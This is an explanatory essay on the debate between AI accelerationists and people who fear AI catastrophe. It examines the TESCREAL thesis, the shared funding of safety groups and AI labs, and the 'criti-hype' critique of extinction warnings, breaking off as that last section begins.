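# How outsiders lump techno-optimism and AI risk concern together, and what it costs

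## Who are the techno-optimists, and who are the people who fear AI catastrophe?

Techno-optimism is the view that faster technological progress, including in artificial intelligence (AI), is the main way to improve human welfare and that nobody should hold it back. Catastrophic-risk concern is the view that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and that preventing this deserves priority. Techno-optimists tend to want governments to leave AI developers alone, while people who fear catastrophe tend to want governments to restrain them. Yet journalists, scholars, activists and politicians often lump the two together as one ideology, one sales pitch or one Silicon Valley circle, and some people have serious arguments for doing so.

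Many readers first heard of the two camps in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. The British magazine Prospect explained the affair as an apparent quarrel between "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who think AI catastrophe is likely, and "accelerationists", who think faster AI research will save lives.

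### The case for speed

The best-known statement of techno-optimism is Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Andreessen worked on the early web browsers Mosaic and Netscape and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He traces economic growth to more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he calls technology "the only perpetual source of growth". He argues that markets steer technology better than planners can, because buyers and sellers have relevant knowledge that planners lack. He describes AI as a "universal problem solver" that could reduce deaths from disease and car crashes. He therefore claims that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths a delayed AI would have prevented are "a form of murder", a line 404 Media put in its headline.

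That conclusion assumes that fast AI will not itself kill people on a large scale, which Andreessen hardly argues for in the manifesto. Someone who thinks it might could use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. Andreessen dismisses the possibility in a phrase ("not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse") and lists the worriers' ideas as enemies. A section headed "The Enemy" describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, conducted under many names. The first is "existential risk", the philosophers' term for threats to humanity's survival or its long-term prospects, and the list also includes "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "sustainability". People who study extinction and people who study biased algorithms have often been at odds with each other, so Andreessen is also lumping different groups together. His firm was still promoting the essay in January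 2026, when it reposted the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss it.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible and opposes attempts to slow them. A pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, introduced it in a May 2022 tweet quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out a theory for the movement in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In December 2023, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, founder of the AI hardware start-up Extropic (Fortune, 2023). Verdon's followers call people who want to slow AI down "decels".

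The two authors base their theory on physics. They argue that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, and that this tendency produces life. Intelligence, in their account, does the same on a shorter timescale. They see firms and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, which makes capitalism "a form of intelligence". They argue that such a system adapts best when it keeps many different experiments going, and that regulation reduces this variety. They conclude that people should let the market find uses for AI and follow the "will of the universe". They contrast their position with that of the "anti-AGI factions of EA". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do, and EA is effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

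Even if the physics were right, people would have no reason to help the universe towards where it is already heading. Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticises both camps, makes this objection in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. The article also quotes Verdon's estimate that an existential catastrophe from AGI has a "zero or near zero probability".

Andreessen names Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, and observers usually group him with e/acc. But they disagree about what progress is for. Andreessen says that the machines "work for us" and that the union of markets and technology may be the most "pro-human" thing there is. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and argues that intelligence will have to move beyond human bodies if it is to spread to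 the stars. Verdon considers himself a post-humanist. A reader can share Andreessen's enthusiasm for cheap energy and new medicines and still find a post-human future appalling.

### The case for fear

People who fear AI catastrophe have no manifesto of comparable fame, but many have signed a one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. It also lists the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The longer list in the *Statement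 on AI Risk* includes people well outside the industry, such as the climate writer Bill McKibben and the US congressman Ted Lieu.

The sentence gives no probability, no account of how AI might kill everyone, and no remedy. According to its preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might make it easier. Its brevity probably helps explain why such a wide range of people signed it. It also means that a signature shows only agreement that extinction is a risk worth reducing, not support for pausing research or passing laws.

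A stronger statement followed in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that development could proceed safely and strong public support for it. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed too. The institute's own *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) adds Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. It names none of the three company heads who had signed in 2023.

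Much of the theory and funding behind the fear of AI catastrophe comes from a few overlapping movements. One is effective altruism, which uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Its best-known figure is William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012. The movement became known for recommending donations for malaria nets and for advising talented graduates that they might do more good by earning a large salary and giving it away. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, followed that advice, and his conviction for fraud badly damaged the movement's reputation.

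MacAskill also wrote *What We Owe the Future*, a popular defence of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Torres sets out the reasoning this way. If humanity survives the next century or so, it may spread into space and last for an immense time, in which case nearly everyone who will ever live has not yet been born. Someone who wants to help as many people as possible should therefore care most about whether those people get to exist, which extinction would prevent. A well-designed AGI could help bring about that future and a badly designed one could prevent it, so a longtermist has reason to care a great deal about how companies build AGI.

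The rationalist community is older than either name. Its members, many of them on the website LessWrong, try to reason more accurately and correct their own biases. Its central writer is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that a misaligned AGI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would kill everyone. He has called for a ban on building AGI.

Writers disagree about how far AI was always the point of effective altruism. Torres describes a movement that began with global poverty and shifted towards the far future. An essay at Techdirt argues that the poverty work was largely a recruiting front. It quotes a 2012 forum post in which MacAskill wrote that, for anyone who takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, reducing that risk has "dwarfed" the relief of poverty. The quotations in the essay are good evidence of what several leading figures thought. They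 are much weaker evidence about the members who joined because of the work on malaria nets, and they have no bearing on people who fear AI but were never part of the movement, such as Steve Bannon.

### The people who worry about AI now

AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms that AI already does, such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power. Its position is clearest in a reply to an open letter from the other camp. The letter, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asked laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments for six months. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published the reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. DAIR's founder, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The statement says that the harms of AI "are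 real and present" and come from the acts of people and corporations. It asks regulators for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices.

Another of those researchers, the linguist Emily Bender, later wrote *The AI Con* with Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR. In *Taking on the AI Con*, an interview by Hendrix (2025), Hanna predicted that AI would make jobs worse rather than eliminate them, with workers supervising chatbots or returning as gig workers after a layoff. Bender called the hope that AI will solve the climate crisis "magical thinking". She also described laws that protect the right to organise as an important kind of AI regulation.

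### Two questions

It helps to ask everyone in these groups the same two questions. Will AI soon transform the world? Should governments or companies slow its development, or should governments regulate it tightly?

| | Yes, slow it or regulate it tightly | No, let developers get on with it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI will soon transform the world** | Yoshua Bengio | Marc Andreessen |
| **AI will not soon transform the world** | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | Yann LeCun |

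Bengio thinks that AI systems could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years", and he signed the call for a prohibition. Andreessen expects an "intelligence takeoff" and thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Bender and Hanna doubt that ever larger language models will turn into anything like a mind, but they want strong rules because employers and governments already use the systems badly. Fewer famous people both doubt that AI will become so capable and oppose strong rules. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, comes closest, but he expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually. He has argued that large language models will not get them there, and that laws should cover AI products but not research.

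People who lump the two groups together focus on their shared belief that AI will be transformative and ignore their disagreement over whether to welcome or fear it. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White objects that effective altruists and effective accelerationists both assume a super-powerful AI is "just around the corner". A KQED programme with Bender and Hanna presented AI's boosters and doomers as "flip sides of the same coin". Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, treats belief in transformative AI as a single cult-like creed, according to which the technology is "promising/threatening seismic changes" to work and politics. That phrase combines the promise Andreessen emphasises with the threat Bengio emphasises.

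People in the bottom row of the grid naturally group Bengio and Andreessen together, because the two share a belief about AI's power that Bender and Hanna reject. Those who reject that belief need not care much about disagreements among those who hold it. But a legislator considering a bill has to answer the second question, on which Bengio and Andreessen are opponents and Bengio and Bender might be allies. The grid can't show whether they would be, because it counts both a ban on superintelligence and a law protecting union organisers as regulation, though the two have little else in common.

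Some people are both hopeful about AI and afraid of it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that AI carries a risk of extinction, and their companies kept building it. The hope and the fear are compatible, because an AI able to cure most diseases might also be able to do enormous damage. People outside the companies combine them too. Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, points out that Yudkowsky, who wants a ban, also has ambitions for humanity that include "perfect health" and immortality. In Hardin's account, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants people to "rapidly develop" AI tools that cure diseases but considers smarter-than-human machines unacceptably dangerous. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, defends a slower pace on accelerationist grounds: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

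The company heads are hardest to place on the second question. Torres says Altman keeps "one foot in the AI safety camp" because he has argued for government regulation of projects like his own. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a number of key figures in AI called for slower development because of catastrophic risks. When someone who sells AI makes such a call, listeners may fairly wonder whether the seller is warning about the product or boasting about its power.

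### Four claims about the two camps

Four claims recur in arguments about the two camps. The shared-ideology claim is that both hold the same basic beliefs and differ only on tactics. Torres, who with Gebru groups seven such movements under the acronym TESCREAL, calls their visions of the future "more or less identical". The advertising claim is that warnings of extinction serve to make AI products look powerful and attract money. The distraction claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. The single-movement claim is that concern about AI catastrophe is the doctrine of one movement, effective altruism, rather than a widespread worry.

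The shared-ideology and advertising claims treat the two camps as one because they attribute to them a common faith or a common commercial interest. The distraction claim usually accompanies this merger, as it does in White's essay, but doesn't depend on it. Someone could believe that Bengio is sincere and not allied with Andreessen, and still think he takes up attention that should go to mistreated workers.

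People who make the single-movement claim treat the two camps as opponents, but they reduce everyone who fears AI catastrophe to a small sect. Scribner reports that in September 2026 the US Defense Department posted the words "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Officials who talk this way do not confuse Yudkowsky with Andreessen, but they leave out McKibben, Bannon and others who worry about AI without belonging to the movement.

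## Are the two camps really one ideology?

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make the most developed argument that the two camps are one ideology in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Torres coined the acronym while they were drafting the paper because, as Torres explains in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, their story needed so many long words ending in "ism" that it became hard to follow. The letters stand for seven movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to turn human beings into something longer-lived, cleverer or otherwise better. Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, libertarian in its politics and most active around 1990. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to start improving itself so quickly that it ends history as we know it. Cosmists, in the modern sense, look forward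 to merging with machines and spreading through space. The last three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the movements behind much of the fear of AI catastrophe.

Gebru and Torres wanted to know which beliefs are driving companies to build AGI. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists their evidence: the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They also make an engineering argument, which appears in the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. Engineers can test a system that has a particular purpose, but nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything. That argument would be just as good or bad if the people building AGI had never heard of transhumanism. The argument about ideology, which is the one that bears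 on the two camps, runs roughly as follows across the paper and Torres's essays:

1. The seven movements descend, through transhumanism, from the eugenics of the early twentieth century.
2. Their communities overlap, because the same people belong to several of them.
3. Their members hope for the same future, in which vast numbers of "posthumans", many of them digital, spread across the universe.
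4. They see AGI as the way to reach that future, so building it is their common project.

Torres concludes that people who fear AGI and people who want it quickly belong to a single movement.

Effective accelerationism is not among the seven ideologies in the acronym TESCREAL, and it was only a few months old when Torres coined the term in late 2022. Torres fitted it in later, in a Truthdig essay that calls the two camps' visions of the future "more or less identical". On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres writes, accelerationism and effective altruism would be about an inch apart, and AI ethics would be some three feet from both. Torres calls the quarrel between the first two a "family dispute" and sees no need to add a letter for accelerationism, because the acronym already names the family. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the web page where Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents the paper,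 repeats the line about identical visions.

How many people the argument covers depends on who counts as a "TESCREAList", and Torres has defined the term in different ways. The 2023 essay on the acronym first applies it to someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later to anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". The second definition would include a nurse who gives to malaria charities through an effective altruist group and reads LessWrong. In a later essay for sceptics of the acronym, Torres set a stricter test, under which a TESCREAList must want posthumans to come into existence and some effective altruists don't qualify. This test is fairer, but it makes it true by definition that TESCREALists share a vision. It leaves open how many of the people who fear AI hold that vision, which is what the critics dispute.

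### Descent from eugenics

The early eugenicists, following Francis Galton, tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres connect them to modern transhumanism chiefly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The word "transhumanism" dates from 1957, according to *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Globaia's visual guide to their paper. Gebru and Torres see a second wave of eugenics in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of altering people within a single generation, and they treat the TESCREAL movements as its main example.

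As well as pointing to ancestry, they argue that the old attitudes survive, above all a preoccupation with IQ. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to establish the study of existential risk, once sent the Extropians' mailing list an email claiming that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He has apologised for the slur it contained, though Torres says he never withdrew the claim. One possible threat to humanity's future that Bostrom listed in his academic work was that less intellectual people would have more children. The Truthdig essay also cites a former effective altruist who told Vox that leaders had tested a system for scoring members that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

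These examples are damaging to the people concerned, and Bostrom is an important figure, but generalizing from them to seven whole movements is much harder to defend. *Against TESCREALISM*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, traces effective altruism to William MacAskill, Toby Ord and, before them, Peter Singer, none of whom the blogger considers a eugenicist. If descent were enough, the blogger argues, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. Torres has a partial answer, in that Ord co-wrote a defence of transhumanism with Bostrom and took a job at Bostrom's institute before effective altruism existed, a much closer connection than distant ancestry. But this doesn't apply to Singer, whose 1972 case for helping the global poor was not influenced by Bostrom.

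Hostile critics also disagree about where longtermism came from. Torres says it grew out of effective altruism in the early 2010s. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026), Crary, who calls longtermism toxic, places its origin in Silicon Valley and objects to the usual description of it as a late form of effective altruism. Both can point to real connections, but when two critics with similar aims give different histories, readers should be slow to treat either history as the explanation of what members now believe.

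In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh gave a different reply on the blog of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which favours a left-wing, democratic kind of transhumanism. They share some of Gebru and Torres's complaints about the ideas, and more of those about the billionaires. But they say that each of the philosophies has a progressive wing that the acronym leaves out, and that some of the philosophies' tenets are incompatible. Socialist transhumanists are a problem for the claim about ancestry, because they have the same intellectual roots but reached different politics. However, Hughes and Sennesh go too far when they call the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory. Gebru and Torres mostly cite published writings and public donations, and their argument doesn't depend on the people involved plotting in secret.

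*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Torres and Gebru's method to their own ideas. It traces their talk of secular religion and promised paradises to disputes among Christian theologians in the early and middle twentieth century. Even if the post has its history right, few of Torres's readers would give up their view of AGI on learning that a theologian had once said something similar. They would want to know whether the view was true. A longtermist's ideas should be judged the same way, even if they came through Julian Huxley.

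Even an accurate history of the two camps' shared origins would leave out many people who fear AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to the subject after long careers building neural networks. Steve Bannon, who signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, has spent years attacking transhumanism.

### The same people and the same money

The claim that the communities overlap is the easiest of the four to check, and much of it is correct. The data behind Globaia's guide correctly list Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as Extropians in the 1990s. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose stated mission was to "accelerate toward artificial intelligence". He later changed his mind about the danger, and the institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, became the best-known source of warnings. He had also started the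 Singularity Summit conference with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and it helped DeepMind's founders get early money from Thiel. Ben Goertzel, who wrote modern cosmism's manifesto and popularised the term AGI, worked for a time at Yudkowsky's institute. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had earlier worked for Goertzel.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has mocked the idea that he belongs in this group, saying "I've never in my life met a cosmist." Torres can reply that the acronym describes a history. The Truthdig essay compares the seven movements to suburbs that have sprawled into one another since the late 1980s, and it concedes that Extropianism is mostly defunct. Goertzel's time at Yudkowsky's institute shows that cosmists had a place in that history. But Habryka's remark counts against Gebru and Torres's other claim, that the communities still overlap,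 because very few people now seem to call themselves cosmists.

The financial ties between the two camps are easier to trace than the intellectual ones. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind. He also helped to start the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In 2021, when former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the largest donor to effective altruist causes, also took part. A year later, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX group invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

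In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that distributes much of Moskovitz's money, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI's founders had already announced pledges of $1 billion, so the board seat mattered more than the money, and the foundation explained the grant mainly as a way to influence how OpenAI handled safety. The foundation also disclosed that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Daniela later co-founded Anthropic with her brother.

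Even with good intentions, a grant made to influence a laboratory's safety work also funds the laboratory, and an investor who buys shares to keep an eye on a company profits if the company grows. Torres is right that people who feared AGI helped to start and fund the companies now racing to build it. But the advertising claim depends on a separate question, which is whether these people also gain from issuing warnings.

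Still, the payments connect safety funders with AI laboratories, not with Guillaume Verdon, who started e/acc, or Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm. Thiel, who gave money to both Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind, is one of the few large funders with ties to several of these groups. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres credit a group of current and former billionaires, among them Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Andreessen, with putting tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. That total combines money from people who want AI restrained and people who want it left alone, so it can't show that they share a purpose.

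Knowing the same people does not produce agreement either. Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy and later joined OpenAI's board. In November 2023, she was one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, who is also a TESCREAList by Torres's definition.

"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, gives a more modest account of the overlap in the same issue of First Monday. It examines four places where the AI safety community forms its views: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. It finds that people from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk have merged into one community, whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. If the people who award a prize, forecast the arrival of AGI and advise graduates on their careers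 all start from the same assumptions, a newcomer may take their agreement for independent confirmation. That is a serious criticism of AI safety as a field, and it doesn't depend on linking the field to eugenics or to Andreessen. It applies only to the organised part of one of the two camps.

Members' own answers suggest that they are a separate community from the techno-optimists. According to a figure quoted in *Against TESCREALISM*, 72 per cent of effective altruists place themselves on the left or centre-left, although Torres says that longtermists are generally libertarians who make an exception for AGI. In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does research on AI alignment, surveyed about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers. Both groups leaned left, and most respondents did not want AI development sped up. People chose whether to answer, so the exact proportions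 deserve little weight, and someone can vote for left-wing parties while disliking most regulation. Neither result shows what members think about posthumans. But Andreessen supported Donald Trump in 2024, and a movement that included both him and these respondents would have little politics in common.

### The same future

Torres makes the strongest case for a shared ideology by comparing how the two camps describe the future. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* that, if people are well enough off, a civilisation that is "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good", and he bases a moral case for settling space on this. Verdon and his colleagues want humanity to travel between the stars and grow in population. MacAskill fears that technological stagnation would make extinction more likely, while Verdon calls stagnation "far more dangerous than growth". Both camps measure progress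 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use all the energy available on a planet, from a star or from a galaxy. Ord proposed adding a level for a civilisation that uses the energy of the whole universe.

Verdon presents his indifference to biological bodies as a break with transhumanism but, as Torres points out, many transhumanists share it. Ord has written that keeping humanity forever as it is now might "squander our legacy". Bostrom would consider it a catastrophe if machines without consciousness replaced us, which implies that conscious machines might be acceptable successors. Verdon and a colleague likewise call the loss of consciousness from the universe the worst possible outcome. Verdon has also said that "EA and e/acc align on quite a few things".

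Some people on the cautious side agree that the two camps want mostly the same things. Somebody asked on Twitter whether there was a version of e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons and a few other dangerous technologies. Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, replied that "the term for that kind of e/acc is 'doomer'". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days while Altman was out, says he is a techno-optimist about nearly everything except building human-level AI, which he thinks could be catastrophic. Torres's "family dispute" is a fair description of the disagreement between accelerationists and people like Shear.

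In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Brennan accepts much of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about whether to build AGI, Brennan says, but the disagreement is only possible because both think that the future will soon become very strange, that human minds are nothing special, and that intelligences descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant who met both would notice that they agree about voting, free criticism of rulers and equal laws, and someone explaining American politics to the peasant would need a name for that agreement, such as "liberal democracy". The acronym can help an outsider in Silicon Valley in the same way.

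Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist may find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing without wanting to live for ever or settle other planets. *Against TESCREALISM* gives the example of Brian Tomasik, an effective altruist whose main concern is to prevent extreme suffering. He shares many of the premises but opposes both colonising space and creating digital minds, presumably because there would be more beings to suffer.

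Torres has replied to this kind of objection more than once. In the Truthdig essay on e/acc, Torres says that effective altruism is a "broad tent" and that many of its members have little interest in AGI, so "longtermism" would be a better name for the cautious camp. In the later essay for sceptics, Torres denies ever claiming that everyone in the bundle thinks alike and attributes most of the remaining quarrels to the "narcissism of small differences", Freud's phrase for hostility between people who are nearly the same. Torres compares the movements to places on a map that merge into one spot when seen from across the room.

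But Torres never says what the map's axes measure. If they measure how people feel about posthumans and the settlement of space, Verdon and Yudkowsky do belong close together, and Gebru belongs far from both. If one axis measured how much force people think governments should use to stop companies building AGI, Yudkowsky and Verdon would be at opposite ends of the map, however far back the viewer stood.

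Torres concedes that the two camps differ somewhat even in their ultimate goals. Accelerationists want to maximise the energy that civilisation uses, while longtermists want to maximise moral value, which some of them understand as the total amount of happiness. Torres suggests that using more energy may be the best way to produce more value, so the two goals could coincide in practice. That would depend on the beings using the energy being happy. A civilisation of miserable beings could use a galaxy's worth of energy and rank high on the Kardashev scale, but a longtermist would consider it a disaster.

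A similar difference separates Yudkowsky from Verdon, whom Torres compares in the essay for sceptics. According to Torres, Verdon doesn't mind whether a superintelligent AI adopts human values, provided it is conscious and spreads, and would not object if it replaced humanity. Yudkowsky insists that it share our values. Torres calls this the only significant difference between them and notes that Yudkowsky has also said he could accept the replacement of humanity by something "better". But the two men disagree about what would make a successor better. Yudkowsky expects an AI built with today's methods to kill everyone and leave nothing of value in our place. Two people do not have more or less identical visions if one would welcome that AI and the other would go to great lengths to prevent it, even if both picture Dyson swarms, fleets of solar collectors around a star.

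Torres could answer that much of this is a disagreement about facts. If Verdon became convinced that AGI would wipe out all conscious life, he too would presumably want to stop it. Brennan makes a parallel point in defence of longtermists, arguing that their real quarrel with Torres is over how dangerous AI is compared with climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". A critic of Torres who accepts that argument can't also treat the factual dispute between Shear and the accelerationists as proof that their ideals differ. The reply works for Shear but less well for Yudkowsky and Verdon, who would still disagree about what sort of successor was worth having even if they agreed on every probability.

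### Building AGI as the common project

*TESCREAL*, Torres's entry in an Oxford encyclopedia, says the movement's creed is that humanity must build AGI "as quickly as possible" while making sure that its builders can control it. Nearly everything the two camps fight about comes from the conflict between these two goals. If nobody yet knows how to control AGI, people who care most about speed will keep building it, while those who care most about control will stop.

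Torres recognises that Yudkowsky wants to stop AGI development, but regards the halt as temporary because Yudkowsky would like AGI to be built once researchers have worked out how to give it human values. Brennan describes the same position as a call to pause AI research "indefinitely". Both descriptions are accurate, since Yudkowsky's condition might be met in ten years, in two hundred or never. Until it is met, he is demanding the same thing as someone who never wants AGI. The religious leaders who signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence have no evident interest in projects such as Dyson swarms, yet they also accepted conditions for lifting the ban.

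Brennan also notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. So although the TESCREAL map places Yudkowsky far from Torres and close to Verdon, he and Torres want governments to do much the same thing next, while Verdon wants the opposite. Yudkowsky's hope of resuming later doesn't make him an accelerationist, but it does give Torres good reason to distrust him as an ally and to read the terms of a proposed ban closely, especially who decides when it ends.

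The claim about a common project holds up better as an account of how the race began. DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build AGI when most AI researchers thought the goal was fanciful, and several of their founders and first backers had absorbed ideas about superintelligence from Extropians, rationalists or longtermists. People who expect a machine to transform the universe have unusually strong motives both to build it and to worry about it. Torres's history explains why both reactions appeared early and in the same small circle.

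The same history explains less about the race to build AGI today. Torres grants in Truthdig that Microsoft and Google are "of course driven by the profit motive", and Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone trying to build AGI holds these worldviews. Torres goes further in the later essay, writing that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, but cites no survey of people who work there. An engineer may work on AGI because the problem is interesting and the salary is large. If a company would build the same product without the ideology, its work is weak evidence that the ideology is powerful, even if its chief executive often talks about the ideology's goals.

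### What a common label can do

*Against TESCREALISM* argues more generally that the acronym's way of grouping views could discredit anything. Suppose somebody wanted to attack democracy but had nothing to say against it. They could invent "Demotism", the rule of the people, define it to include fascism and communism as well as democracy, and then list the crimes of the first two. All three do appeal to the people in some way, so the category isn't wholly empty, but it doesn't show what is wrong with democracy.

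Torres would deny that the TESCREAL category is arbitrary in this way. In the later essay, Torres claims that nobody can fully explain the race to build AGI without all seven movements, and challenges Seth Lazar, a philosopher of AI who has called the framework "highly polemical", to try. Torres has a point, since the mailing lists, jobs and donations show that the seven have far more to do with one another than fascism has with democracy. But movements can share a history without sharing an ideology. A history of the atomic bomb has to include both the generals and the physicist Leo Szilard, but it would badly mislead readers if it gave them the same opinion. Szilard helped persuade the American government to start work on the bomb, and in 1945 he petitioned the president against dropping it on Japan without warning.

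The trouble is partly that Torres uses the word both to name a line of intellectual descent and to accuse. Torres admits as much, writing that Torres and a co-author introduced it for people they consider "deeply problematic" and dangerous. Andreessen once put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, and Torres guesses that he removed it when he realised it was not a compliment. The history can allow for exceptions, such as Tomasik or the donors who care only about malaria, but the accusation tends to include them, because newspaper readers see the charge without the qualifications. Someone suggested to Torres that "posthumanists" would be a plainer name for people who want a posthuman future, and it would at least have directed the criticism at a belief that a person either holds or doesn't. Torres saw the point but said that academics already use that word for something else.

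Someone who thinks it would be terrible for digital minds to replace humanity has good reason to oppose Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Verdon together, whatever they say about one another. Shear and Bensinger have themselves said that their differences with the accelerationists are narrow. "One ideology" is a defensible description of what this fairly small group of writers and founders hopes for, though even within it Yudkowsky and Verdon disagree about which successors would be worth having.

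The claim that the two camps share one ideology fails as a description of them. The cautious side includes Hinton, Bannon, effective altruists who joined to help fund malaria nets, and signatories who simply don't want to die. Most of what is distinctive in the vision attributed to both camps is not common to all these people. On the other side, Andreessen's "pro-human" optimism is hard to reconcile with Verdon's indifference to whether people survive. An ideology also normally includes some idea of what its followers should do, and Bengio and Andreessen disagree about that.

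The overlap in people and money is harder for the cautious camp to answer than the claim that the two camps share a creed. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy feared what AGI might do, yet they helped fund the companies that are building it. Their stated reasons may be their real ones, but outsiders who see the same names on the warnings and the lists of investors can reasonably question the purpose of the warnings.

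## Do extinction warnings sell AI and hide its present harms?

Critics of the AI industry usually claim both that extinction warnings advertise AI and that they distract from its present harms, but the two claims need different evidence. A warning could attract investors without drawing attention away from problems such as biased software, or it could crowd those problems out of the news even if it cost the speaker a fortune.

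### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 online essay, where he told critics of technology "You're Doing it Wrong". Seymour (2026) quotes his definition in *The extinction pitch*: "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic of this kind believes whatever a company says its product can do, but calls it terrible instead of wonderful. This gives the critic a dramatic story and the company apparently independent support for its claim that the product works.

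Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* gives an example from the backlash against social media. The journalist Joseph Bernstein pointed out that alarm about political disinformation "supports Facebook's sales pitch". Anyone who believes that targeted messages on Facebook produced Brexit and elected Donald Trump should also believe that a Facebook ad will sell shoes.

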